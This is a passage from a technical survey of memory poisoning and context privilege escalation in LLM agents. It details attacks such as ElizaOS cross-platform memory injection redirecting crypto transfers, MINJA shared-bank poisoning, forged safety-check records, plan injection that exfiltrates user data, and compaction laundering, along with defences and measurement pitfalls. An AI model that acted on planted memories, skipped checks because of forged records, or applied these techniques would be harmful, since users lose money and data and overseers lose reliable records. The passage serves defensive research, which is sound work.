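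Planted text may have less effect in a larger collection, but size alone isn't much protection. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which the attack succeeded less often as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. However, PoisonedRAG itself used complete sets of Wikipedia passages, and *Divide and Doubt* (2026), which follows its set-up, gives the sizes of two of them as 2.7 million and 5.2 million. A planted text competes mainly with the documents closest to the question, so the number of good matches already in the collection probably matters more than the total.

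Before evaluating the answers, *Divide and Doubt* also counts how many planted passages the search returns. Anyone testing their own agent should do the same. An attack that fails because the search missed the planted text may still work on a slightly different question, so a failure is better evidence of resistance when the model read the text and rejected it.

Some systems link facts into a graph instead of searching separate passages. *KEPo* (2026) attacked these systems by presenting a false claim as a later development of a true one. The search still found the right group of facts, but the group now included the false claim.

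Planted text can be harmful even if it contains no instruction. The thesis on construction regulations describes another study in which normal-looking reference material led five open models to give harmful answers in most attempts. For coding agents, *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists attacks that use poisoned examples, documentation or software dependencies to influence the code a model writes. If the maintainer's agent looks up a library's documentation during the review, everyone who can edit that documentation belongs in the writer column of her inventory.

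## Who can write to the interaction history

The agent writes much of the interaction history (h) itself, often just after reading text from strangers. If it saves a stranger's claim, later sessions may load that claim as something the agent learned or did. To fill in the writer column for h, the maintainer needs to know who can edit the file or database that stores the history and whose words the agent might copy into it.

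### Five kinds of history

| Kind | Where it is usually stored | Who can edit it there | Whose text the agent may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running transcript | The harness's memory and a session file, or the provider's servers | Programs running under the user's account, or the provider | Anyone whose text the agent reads during the session |
| Summary of the transcript | In place of the older messages, and sometimes in saved memory too | Anyone who can edit the transcript or the saved memory | Anyone whose text the model considers worth keeping |
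| Saved memories | Files on the user's machine, or a database | Anyone with write access to the files or database | Anyone whose text the agent reads in a session where it saves something |
| Bank of past task records | A database, sometimes shared by all users | Administrators, and anyone who gains their access | Every user who shares the bank |
| Plan | The harness's record of the current session | Software with access to that record, such as a compromised browser extension | Anyone whose text the agent reads before it makes or revises the plan |

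A past task record contains a request and the steps the agent took to carry it out. When a similar request arrives, the harness adds the closest records to the context as examples.

Patlan and colleagues note in a workshop paper that ChatGPT and Claude keep conversations on their companies' servers, which largely prevents outsiders from editing them. Many agents instead keep their history on the user's device or with another company, so there are more places where someone could change it.

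An agent can also distort its history without an attacker. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao et al., 2026) describes tests in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent answered questions in a new one. The saved notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

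History may also accumulate outside the official memory feature. In another study that Lin and colleagues cite, researchers gave agents harmful goals through their system prompts and turned off the memory feature. Some agents still passed the goals to later agents through shared files. A notes file in the project therefore belongs in the maintainer's inventory, even if it isn't labeled as memory in the harness.

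### Direct and indirect memory injection

In direct memory injection, the attacker edits the stored record. Patlan and colleagues tested this on the Cosmos Helper Agent, which helps people send tokens on the Cosmos blockchain network. They added an entry to the agent's database, written as a user message, with an instruction to change the recipient of every transfer. When a user later requested an ordinary transfer on a test network, the agent sent the tokens to the attacker's address. The attack needed no malicious web page or message at the time of the request.

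Gaining write access is harder than sending a message, but Patlan and colleagues note that many ElizaOS bots use online storage, which a wrong setting can open to outsiders. Their workshop paper lists poorly protected files on the user's device as another way in. It also cites a DeepSeek database, found open to the public in January 2025, that contained chat histories and access keys. The paper doesn't report that anyone altered those records.

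Indirect memory injection requires no access to the database, but the agent has to save the attacker's text and then act on it in a later session:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved and followed | saved)

A high success rate for one stage can therefore be misleading. Lin and colleagues cite InjecMEM, an attack that needs a single interaction with the agent. It succeeded in 76.6% of cases where the agent retrieved the planted memory, but in only 35.6% of cases overall.

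### From a Discord message to a transfer on X

In Patlan and colleagues' earlier test on X, tagging posts as data failed when the ElizaOS agent's history contained a recent genuine transfer. The owner had sent the request for that transfer directly to ElizaOS, not through X.

The researchers found that a transfer made elsewhere affected the agent's behaviour on X because ElizaOS kept its entire conversation history in one external database, which covered all sessions, users and connected apps. ElizaOS regularly gave this history to its plugins as context so that the agent could refer to earlier tasks and correct mistakes.

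They then used the shared database for an indirect memory injection:

1. The attacker sent the agent a message on Discord. Between harmless questions, it contained a fake exchange in the format ElizaOS used for its own records. The exchange included the output that the agent should give for a transfer, with the attacker's address in it.
2. The agent answered only the last question, which was about flowers. ElizaOS saved the whole message, including the fake exchange.
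3. Another user later asked the agent on X to transfer some ETH. ElizaOS added the shared history to the context.
4. The agent followed the fake exchange and sent the ETH to the attacker's address.

The transfer took place on the Sepolia test network. The attacker had no access to the database or the victim's account, and the victim had no reason to suspect that a Discord conversation could affect a transfer on X. ElizaOS hid the wallet's keys from the model, but this didn't protect the money because the model could still trigger a transfer.

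If ElizaOS had kept each user's history separate, the Discord message would have affected only the attacker's own later requests. Any bot that serves a whole community from one history, such as the support bots on ElizaOS's Discord server, has the same risk. The recorded transfer shows only that the attack is possible. Patlan and colleagues used a simulated benchmark, CrAIBench, to measure how often it works.

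### Why false records are persuasive

Many defences against prompt injection work by telling the model to distrust outside text. The model may not apply this warning to the history, because the history looks like a record of the agent's own actions. Patlan and colleagues suggest that the model treats a new transfer as normal when it finds a similar one earlier in the context. ElizaOS also had no independent way to check whether a transfer matched the user's wishes.

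Models also tend to imitate examples in their context, a capability called in-context learning. Developers use it when they retrieve records of similar tasks. A model that reads how an earlier task went will often handle the new one the same way, but it may imitate a false record just as readily.

A record can also give the agent a reason to skip work. If the history shows that the tests passed an hour ago, running them again seems wasteful. Relying on such records is sensible as long as they're genuine, because an agent that repeated every check would lose much of the benefit of having a memory.

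### Poisoning a shared bank with ordinary requests

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an attacker can poison a bank of task records just by using the agent. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker can't edit the bank directly or change anyone else's request. The attack requires all users to share one bank, which the researchers say is common in existing agent frameworks. If each user had a separate bank, the attacker would first have to pose as the victim, for example by taking over their account.

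For each new request q, the agents in the study retrieve the k most similar records, and the model receives

(q_1, R_1), (q_2, R_2), …, (q_k, R_k), q

Here q_i is an earlier request and R_i is the reasoning the agent wrote for it. The model uses these examples to write the reasoning for q.

Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to return patient B's prescriptions whenever someone asks about patient A. The attacker asks ordinary questions about A and adds a false reason for looking under B. The agent accepts the reason, and the harness saves the request along with the agent's reasoning. The attacker then repeats the requests, gradually removing the false reason, but the agent still looks under B because it imitates its saved examples. Eventually the saved history contains normal-looking questions about A paired with reasoning about B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves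 those records and may make the same mistake.

Dong and colleagues tested agents for health records, online shopping and exam questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the false reasoning the attacker wanted to store. Other users later made requests about the targeted patient, drug, product or term, and an average of 76.8% of those requests also produced false reasoning. This rate ranged from 57.0% for swapped patients to 98.9% for one version of the shopping agent.

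The main experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, released in 2023 and 2024, so these rates are now of historical interest. The conditions also favoured the attacker. For the health and shopping agents, the researchers mixed 15 attack requests with 50 harmless ones, none of which concerned the target, so a request about patient A had few close matches other than the attacker's records. A real hospital's memory bank would probably contain genuine records about the same patient.

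Adding harmless records weakened the attack in only one of three further tests. When the researchers increased the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% in the swapped-patient test but stayed above 80% in the swapped-drug and shopping tests.

User feedback may not keep false records out either. The shopping agent saved only tasks that the user considered successful, but the attacker was the user who made that judgment for the attack requests.

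### Adding a step to a web agent's plan

Agent-E, the web-browsing agent with a separate planner, checks its progress against its plan after every step. In their workshop paper, Patlan and colleagues tested plan injection by inserting malicious steps into this plan. Another agent, Browser-use, has no separate plan, so they changed its stored record of the current task instead.

The comparison covered additions unrelated to the user's task, additions on the same subject, and chains of steps that led from the task to the attacker's goal, with each step seeming to follow from the one before. In one such chain, the user wanted a recipe, and the added steps were to find restaurants serving the dish, look up the user's address to choose the nearest one, and send the address to an outside site.

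The first benchmark had 15 cases for each type of attack, and the researchers ran each case five times on Agent-E. When the added step was to express a particular opinion, the agent did so in 94.7% of runs if the step fitted the subject and in 70.7% if it didn't. For false answers to factual questions, the rates were 18.7% and 0%. The agent can find evidence against a false population figure, but it has less evidence to use when judging which product was the most influential.

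Attempts to steal private data never succeeded when the steps were unrelated. They succeeded in 35.6% of runs when the steps were on the same subject and in 53.3% when the steps were chained.

The second benchmark had 45 web tasks, and the attacker always tried to send the user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site. Without defences, prompt injection and altered history both succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers put tags around web content and added safety instructions to the system prompt. These measures greatly reduced the success rate of prompt injection, but chained additions to the history or plan still succeeded 46% of the time against Agent-E and 63% against Browser-use. According to the paper, plan injection succeeded up to three times as often as comparable prompt attacks.

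The tags surrounded web content but not the plan, so they predictably gave the plan little protection. The researchers also wrote directly into the agents' records and used a language model to tailor each addition to the agent's progress. Their results show how much damage an attacker can do with that access, but not how easy it is to get. Both agents relied mainly on GPT-4o, so the percentages are also out of date.

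### Forged records of completed checks

In July 2026, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues forged records of an agent's reasoning in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*. Their attack, FARMA, adds entries stating that the agent, or some earlier part of the process, has already carried out a safety check. The agent then skips the check because its own log shows it as done, even though the entries contain no instruction to skip it.

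Choi and colleagues did something similar in the pull request whose description imitated an earlier tool result. That forgery affected one review, but a forged memory could affect every session that retrieves it. For example, the maintainer's agent might find a note that several earlier reviews had verified this contributor's work and that its tests didn't need to be run again.

FARMA first adds three forged entries to the log, then ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The extra entries make the agent more likely to retrieve a forgery. They also make the false practice look well established, which can defeat a defence that flags entries that differ from the rest.

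The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of agent, model and defence. The results without a defence were:

| Agent | What the attacker wanted | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Health records | Import patient data without checking it | 100% |
| Question answering | Answer without looking up evidence | 52% |
| Shopping | Buy a product without comparing alternatives | 48% |

A false record seems to have more influence when the agent has little else to base its decision on. The health-records agent faced a simple choice, and nothing in its context contradicted the forged log. The other two agents also had retrieved passages or product listings to consider. Plan injection gave a similar result, with false facts much less effective than opinions.

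Karamchandani and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely with an empty memory and unsafely with the forged entries. This excludes agents that would have skipped the check anyway. But an agent in regular use would also have genuine records of completed checks, which might weaken the attack.

FARMA assumes that the attacker can write to the agent's memory and mark entries as the agent's own verified work. The attacker might do this through a compromised plugin, a shared memory or an insider. The test models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, date from 2024, so the success rates are no guide to current models.

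### How outside text gets saved

In June 2026, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, studied attackers who can't edit an agent's storage or write its prompt. These attackers can only place text in web pages, emails, files and other material that the agent will read. The study describes four write channels, or ways for such text to enter long-term memory:

- **Explicit instruction:** A passage tells the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys.
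- **Saving policy:** The system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the agent decides that a passage qualifies.
- **Summary:** The context fills up or the session ends, so the model summarizes the conversation and the harness saves the result.
- **New skill:** The agent turns a completed task into a set of instructions for similar tasks. The harness can then load these instructions as stored knowledge.

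Dash and colleagues attribute the problem to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which doesn't reliably separate instructions from data and can lose track of where a passage came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and ask for summaries without distinguishing between sources.

The other five lie in the agent's design. All sources share one context, and nothing checks a memory or a new skill before the agent saves it. An outsider can also influence when the agent summarizes, because a long document helps fill the context. An agent that refines its skills after each use may treat a malicious step as sound because it ran without an error.

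The researchers built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 test cases and six classes of attack. They tested OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, both running GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. In the first session of each test, the agent did an ordinary task that involved the planted text. The researchers then checked whether the attacker's message was in the agent's memory. In a second session, they asked about a related subject and checked whether the message influenced the agent.

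The table gives the share of attacks that were saved, the share of saved entries that later influenced the agent, and the overall success rate, which is the product of the two.

| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: then used | OpenClaw: overall | Hermes: saved | Hermes: then used | Hermes: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
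| Instruction triggered when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated so that the summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| False fact presented as useful information | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of a successful task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Malicious step in a new skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

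The attacks succeeded about 5% of the time against OpenClaw and 43% of the time against Hermes Agent, averaged over the attack classes. Since both used the same model, the difference must come largely from the harnesses. Hermes Agent saves information more freely and puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool, so a false entry can remain in storage without affecting anything.

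OpenClaw saved 67.9% of the instructions triggered by the user's agreement, but only 18.3% of those that directly told it to remember something. The user's "yes" may have made the request to save look approved, although the user was probably agreeing to something else. The maintainer could trigger such an instruction by telling her agent to go ahead with the tests.

A different model might have given different results. In the email, Slack and web tests, the researchers also labelled the planted text as outside data and supplied it with the user's request, instead of having the agent fetch it. They excluded memories shared between users, so their figures don't cover attacks like the one on ElizaOS.

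### Attempts on deployed assistants

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Each button is one of the pre-filled links mentioned earlier, and its prompt contains a hidden instruction to remember, for example, that the company is a trusted source. The instruction is part of the prompt (p), and if the assistant follows it, the claim is saved as a memory in h.

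Such an entry can influence later conversations on unrelated subjects, according to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a button on a blog post, which makes an AI assistant save praise for a company. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to recommend a cloud provider. It strongly recommends that company, which then gets a contract worth millions.

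That story is invented, but Microsoft says it found "numerous real-world attempts" to plant recommendations in this way. An attempt succeeds only if the assistant saves the entry and uses it later. The companies were trying to promote themselves, so the maintainer's list of possible writers should include ordinary businesses as well as thieves and saboteurs.

Earlier assistants were also vulnerable. Karamchandani and colleagues report that an attack called SpAIware used indirect prompt injection to put lasting entries into ChatGPT's memory, and that OpenAI took more than two months to fix the flaw. They also mention that the security company Salt Labs found authorization flaws in ChatGPT plugins that gave outsiders write access to a user's context. Dash and colleagues cite further cases from 2025 involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock.

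### Who could have written the maintainer's saved notes

In the earlier token count, we assumed that the maintainer's saved notes came only from sessions in which the agent read her own work, but this may no longer be true after the review. If the agent saves a note about the pull request, the note may contain the contributor's words or claims, and the next session could load it even if the maintainer rejects the change.

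In another review with the same token counts, she would have to add the 1,500 tokens of saved notes to the text that outsiders could have written, raising the total from 21,500 to 23,000 tokens, or 57.5% of the context. The notes might contain only one sentence from the contributor, but without a record of each sentence's source, she would have to count all the notes.

Dash and colleagues say that current agents have no robust way to track where a memory came from. The maintainer can recover some of this information by comparing copies of the memory files from before and after each session. If an entry is new or has changed, the request log shows what the agent had read before it made the change. For older entries without a log, the cautious choice is to list everyone whose text the agent may have read.

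She should also check which programs can edit the files. The contributor's code runs on her computer during the tests, and it could change the agent's notes directly if the sandbox lets it write to their folder. The model wouldn't need to read or save any malicious text, so the request log for that session might show nothing unusual.

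## Following text from one part to another

An inventory describes the context at a single step. Suppose the contributor writes in the pull request's description that this project merges documentation changes without running the tests. At step 2, that sentence is part of a tool result, which has the lowest role and lasts only for the session. If the agent saves it as a note about how the project works, next week's session may load it in the user role, alongside the maintainer's preferences. Each week's inventory would be accurate, but neither would show that the note came from the pull request.

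Siu and colleagues argue for checking every step because a security violation at one step corrupts the contexts of later steps. The maintainer likewise has to compare inventories and follow passages between them.

When incoming data becomes part of the history, the harness resends it in the same role and within the same session. The text can take on a different role or outlast the session only if the agent or the harness writes it to a different context source, such as a memory file.

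### Rises in role and in scope

Li and colleagues call such a move context privilege escalation if it gives an attacker's text more authority or a longer reach. In their notation for a source's content (s), role (ρ) and scope (σ), a move from source j to source k is an escalation if it meets either of these conditions:

- **Message-role escalation:** s_j ≃ s_k and ρ_j < ρ_k
- **Cross-scope escalation:** s_j ≃ s_k and σ_j < σ_k

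The sign ≃ means that the two contents are the same or similar. As before, roles rise from tool to system. Scopes rise from one session to one project, then to all of a user's projects. A single move can meet both conditions.

The definition doesn't specify how similar the contents must be. A word-for-word copy clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether a summary does if it keeps the attacker's claim but none of the wording.

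### Twenty moves between five sources

The table shows what text would gain by moving between five sources, with each source's role and scope in brackets. The sources resemble those in real harnesses, though a harness doesn't need to have all five.

| From | To tool result | To project instruction file | To user-wide memory file | To skill description | To commit message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
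| Tool result (tool, session) | – | Both | Both | Both | Role |
| Project instruction file (user, project) | Nothing | – | Scope | Role | Role |
| User-wide memory file (user, all projects) | Nothing | Nothing | – | Role | Role |
| Skill description (system, project) | Nothing | Nothing | Scope | – | Nothing |
| Commit message (system, session) | Nothing | Scope | Scope | Scope | – |

Thirteen of the 20 moves are escalations. Three raise both the role and the scope, five raise only the role, and five raise only the scope. Moving text out of a tool result always raises its role, its scope or both, because it starts with the lowest role and the narrowest scope. Text from strangers also usually arrives in tool results.

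In six of the 13 escalations, the text gains in one respect and loses in the other. For example, an instruction that moves from a commit message to the user-wide memory file drops from the system role to the user role but then reaches every project.

Coding agents often write commit messages. If an agent fixed a bug and repeated a stranger's sentence in its commit message, Claude Code would load that sentence in the system role at the next launch.

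### Escalations in real harnesses

In one of Li and colleagues' demonstrations, a maintainer asked Cline to check a GitHub issue, warned it about prompt injection, and told it to print any malicious instructions instead of following them. The agent recognized the injection and printed it. But Cline finds tool calls by looking for certain tags in the model's reply, and the printed text contained those tags, so the harness carried out the attacker's calls.

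Those calls created a rules file that Cline loads in the system role in later sessions. The file contained a claim that the maintainer had already reviewed the work of certain contributors. The calls also changed Cline's settings to let it run commands without asking. The text had started in an issue, where it had the tool role and a scope of one session. The model had done what the user asked, and the harness caused the escalation.

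In the demonstration with a hidden Gemini CLI instruction file, one of the file's instructions was for the agent to save another in the user's global memory. The user had sandboxed the agent, but its memory tool could still write outside the project, so the saved instruction would reach his other projects even if he deleted the repository it came from.

Text can also pass through a second agent. In the commit message demonstration, Claude Code followed the message and added a comment to a source file. Aider, which was watching the project's files in the background, treated the comment as a request and changed Claude Code's settings.

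### Testing 1,761 paths

CORA, the tool that Li and colleagues used to find context sources, also tests whether text can move between them. It listed 1,761 pairs of sources, or paths, in which the second source had a higher role or wider scope than the first. Of these, 940 had only a higher role, 640 had only a wider scope, and 181 had both.

CORA tested each path in two rounds:

1. It planted an instruction in the lower source and ran the agent, then checked whether the agent had changed the higher source.
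2. It removed the planted text, kept the agent's changes, and relaunched the agent with an unrelated task, such as summarizing the project's structure. It then checked whether the instruction loaded from the higher source and whether the agent followed it.

The instruction asked for something harmless and easy to observe, such as a special tag in the reply. Removing the original text meant that the agent couldn't simply read it again in the second round. The results with GPT-5.5 were:

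| Harness | Paths | Instruction loaded | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 468 | 48% | 47% |
| OpenCode | 246 | 80% | 60% |
| Goose | 244 | 97% | 71% |
| Hermes Agent | 171 | 87% | 53% |
| Codex | 127 | 72% | 63% |
| Cline | 103 | 91% | 78% |
| Gemini CLI | 102 | 100% | 64% |
| Kimi CLI | 74 | 53% | 46% |
| Aider | 62 | 68% | 39% |
| Pi-mono | 58 | 67% | 66% |
| Qwen Code | 55 | 100% | 76% |
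| Claude Code | 51 | 88% | 75% |
| **Total** | **1,761** | **74.7%** | **58.7%** |

OpenClaw lowers the totals considerably because it has more than a quarter of the paths and less than half of them loaded. Without OpenClaw, 84% of paths loaded. When OpenClaw's paths did load, the agent followed the instruction in 222 of 225 cases. Gemini CLI loaded all 102 instructions and followed 65. With GPT-5.4 mini, 1,284 paths loaded and 1,028 changed behaviour, which is similar to the totals for GPT-5.5. In Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, 71% of paths loaded and 61% changed behaviour.

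Some paths failed because the higher source accepted only short values, or because the harness loaded that source only under conditions that the planted text couldn't create by itself. A marker test can mislead for the same reasons.

Li and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on the paths an attacker could use. CORA generated its instructions from a simple template, and a skilled attacker could write better ones or combine several techniques. The list of paths also seems incomplete. Aider has nine verified sources in the system role, five in the user role and two in the assistant role. These allow 9 × 5 + 9 × 2 + 5 × 2 = 73 moves from a lower role to a higher one, but the study lists only 62 paths of any kind for Aider.

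The 58.7% doesn't estimate how often a real attack would succeed. Some paths start from sources that outsiders can't easily write to, such as the user's memory files, and a model that follows a harmless instruction might still refuse a harmful one.

### What summaries do to provenance

Summarizing can raise a passage's role even if nobody tells the agent to copy it. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and Codex. Every summary went back into the context as a user message, even though it could contain text from web pages and tool results. They found code that does the same in eight other harnesses.

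The summary may still show where a claim came from, depending on how the harness passes the old messages to the model that summarizes them. Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue send separate messages with their roles attached. OpenCode, Cline, Aider, OpenHands and pi join everything into one text and mark each speaker with a text label. A document can contain a fake user label, which the model can't reliably tell from a real one.

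In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) put a false approval with such a label into a tool result. In the five harnesses that join the messages, 87–100% of the summaries recorded the approval as the user's own, compared with none in the four that keep the roles. There were only 15 trials per harness, and a larger test put the rate for pi at 67–69%, but the difference between the two groups is still very large. The label mattered most. In another test with pi, the same words succeeded 87% of the time with the false label and 6% without it.

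Summarizing the conversation again didn't remove the false claims. Over five rounds, the share of pi's summaries that attributed the planted text to the user stayed at 67%. The claims also affected agents' plans. When a summary said that the user had put a folder off limits, agents avoided it in 98% of cases if the user had said so and in 92% if the claim was false. When the summary contained no such claim, they avoided it in 6% of cases. In the maintainer's review, such a false restriction could keep the agent away from the file with the malicious change.

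Dabirsiaghi, who works at the security company Pixee, ran most of these tests on artificial conversations. In a live test with pi, the agent ran the attacker's command about half the time. The agent had often noted doubts about the planted text before the summary, and the summary sometimes included them.

### False facts in a summary

Keeping the roles when summarizing doesn't solve the problem of false facts. Fei and colleagues studied programs that read the user's request and work out which actions the agent may take. In one test, the user had said whom to pay, but a notice from an attacker gave a different account number. After the conversation was summarized, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The program then allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% or 59% of cases, depending on the model that wrote the permissions. It never allowed this payment when it read the user's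 own words instead of the summary.

The summarizing models usually flagged injected instructions but rarely flagged false data. An instruction addressed to the agent looks out of place in a bank notice, whereas an account number doesn't. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any checker that has only the text:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Here p_L is the probability that the checker accepts a value from a legitimate source, and p_A is the probability that it accepts one from an attacker. P_L and P_A are the distributions of the text the checker reads in those two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different these distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

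If the distance is 0.1, a checker that accepts 95% of genuine values must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, the distance is 0 and the checker accepts genuine and forged values equally often. A better summarizing prompt can't get around this limit because it also works only on the text, so the harness has to record the source separately.

The harness does have some of that information, since it still has the user's real messages when it makes the summary. Dabirsiaghi tested a program that checks every claim the summary attributes to the user against those messages. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly rejected 2% of the legitimate ones. Fei and colleagues instead keep an exact copy of the user's messages for the program that sets permissions, while the agent reads the summary.

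Saved memories lose their sources in a similar way. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models a prompt to turn outside text into memories, without asking them to track sources. In tests based on AgentDojo, 95.8–100% of the memories presented the text as the user's history, an established procedure or something the user had confirmed. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

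### Inheriting the lowest trust

A common rule in research on information flow is that a derived passage gets no more trust than its least trusted input. If the model writes passage y from inputs x_1 to x_n, then

trust(y) = min{trust(x_1), …, trust(x_n)}

Under this rule, *SPA* gives the summary of an untrusted email the same low trust as the email. Xu and colleagues apply the rule to each claim q in a memory m:

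auth(q, m) ⪯ min{auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q)}

The set supp(q) contains the observations that support the claim q, and auth is the authority of a claim or observation. Because each claim has its own authority, one note could contain a claim with the maintainer's authority and another with the contributor's. A claim's authority can be raised only by an upgrade that the platform itself records, such as a confirmation by the user. Writing in a note that the user confirmed a claim does not raise the claim's authority.

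*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways untrusted text can come to look trusted. The agent can rewrite it in a summary, a trusted tool can repeat it, or an attacker can plant several copies that seem to confirm one another. Inheritance addresses the first two. For the third, Louck's system counts only confirmations from independent, trusted sources.

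In the maintainer's original inventory, outsiders could have written 21,500 of the 40,000 tokens. She had started the agent on the contributor's branch, so the contributor's instruction file was in the context from step 1. Under the inheritance rule, all 3,900 tokens of the agent's own messages and tool calls therefore become untrusted too. This raises the untrusted total to 25,400 tokens, or 63.5%. The review the agent is about to write will also be untrusted, even if it is entirely correct.

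### The cost of the rule

The rule treats every input as if it had influenced the output. *FIDES*, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), gives each model response the combined labels of all the messages and tool descriptions in the context. The paper calls this sound but possibly too conservative. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also warns that an agent's context can quickly become too restricted to be useful. If the maintainer's harness refused every action based on untrusted text, it couldn't post the review she had asked for.

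Louck found that the agents completed 96% of legitimate tasks when independent trusted sources or the user could restore a passage's authority, but only 77% when nothing could. Both versions blocked all the attacks in that test. These results depend on the system labelling every source correctly.

The gradual spread of restrictive labels is called label creep. In simulations, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that the number of agents and the way they share tools strongly affect how far labels spread, but that better design can't fully prevent the loss of usefulness. *Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the others. On an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the label creep with a miss rate of 3.9%. A miss is a label the system dropped but should have kept, so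 this method gives up some of the rule's safety.

The size of the labelled passages also matters. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this problem labelling granularity. Lin and colleagues describe a test of LinEra, a system that deletes every memory derived from a deleted message. When each memory summarized a whole session, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories. When each memory covered four messages, the same deletion erased 3.8%. The agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session memories, and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-message memories.

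Deleting only the original text keeps more memories but can leave the damage in place. In another study that Lin and colleagues cite, an agent had learned new skills from harmful ones. Removing the harmful skills restored little of its performance, while removing everything derived from them restored more. The maintainer can reduce how much such a clean-up deletes by having the agent save short notes with one claim each, and by recording which passages the agent had read before writing each note.

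## Testing how far each part can steer the agent

Under the inheritance rule, every input counts as an influence, but an agent may ignore one planted sentence and act on another. The maintainer can measure each part's influence by planting harmless text in one part at a time and comparing what the agent does with and without it.

### What to measure

Researchers commonly report three measures. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share it completes correctly and without harmful side effects when the context contains planted text. The attack success rate is the share of attack trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

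Suppose the maintainer runs 50 test reviews without planted text and the agent gets 45 right, so its benign utility is 90%. She then repeats them with planted text. The agent gets 40 right (80% utility under attack), follows the planted instructions in 6 (a 12% attack success rate) and makes some other mistake in 4. Those 4 also lower the utility under attack, because an attack that only confuses the agent can still spoil a review.

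Attack success rates are comparable only if researchers counted success the same way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines two methods for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, with published success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the second had one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per response gives at least one success about 98% of the time.

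Errors in judging success also distort the rate. If a language model decides whether each attack worked, the expected measured rate is

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. With a true rate of 1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the measured rate would be almost 6%. Chouldechova and colleagues also give an example of two systems with the same true rate of 50%. With a judge that is 80% accurate on both, the measured rates could be 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. The maintainer can avoid most of these errors by choosing a target that ordinary software can check, such as whether a certain word appears in the review.

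### How CrAIBench injects into one part at a time

Patlan and colleagues used CrAIBench, a set of simulated cryptocurrency tasks based on AgentDojo, to measure how often memory injection works. In AgentDojo, the data that an agent's tools return has marked slots that a tester can fill with planted text. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks for an order to buy ETH, and the planted text gives a reason to buy a different token. Software then checks what changed in the simulated environment.

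AgentDojo had no memory, so the researchers added a summary of past plans and actions, which the agent receives along with the user's request. To test memory injection, they put the malicious text in this summary and left the data slots empty. To test prompt injection, they switched off the memory and filled the slots. In the notation of the formula, they compared

(p_t, d_t, k, h_t ⊕ δ) with (p_t, d_t ⊕ δ, k, h_t)

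The main tests used tasks with several steps:

| Domain | Actions available | Tasks | Injections | Style of the injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (transfers, staking) | 9 | 25 | 50 | Blunt |
| Trading | 13 | 78 | 390 | Persuasive |
| DAO/NFT (group votes, digital collectibles) | 11 | 32 | 124 | Most manipulative |
| **Total** | **33** | **135** | **564** | |

Another 31 single-step tasks, with 121 injections, were meant for smaller models. In the conference version of the paper, Patlan and colleagues combine the two sets, for a total of 166 tasks and 685 injections.

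The researchers ran the multi-step cases on four models, each with three system prompts. The default prompt had no specific advice about attacks. The secure prompt warned against risky instructions in tool results and memory, and the confirmation prompt required the user's approval before any transaction. With all three prompts, a line before the retrieved text told the model to treat that text as data.

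### The 55.1% result

Adding up the paper's results across all domains and system prompts gives these attack success rates:

| Model | Prompt injection | Memory injection |
|---|---|---|
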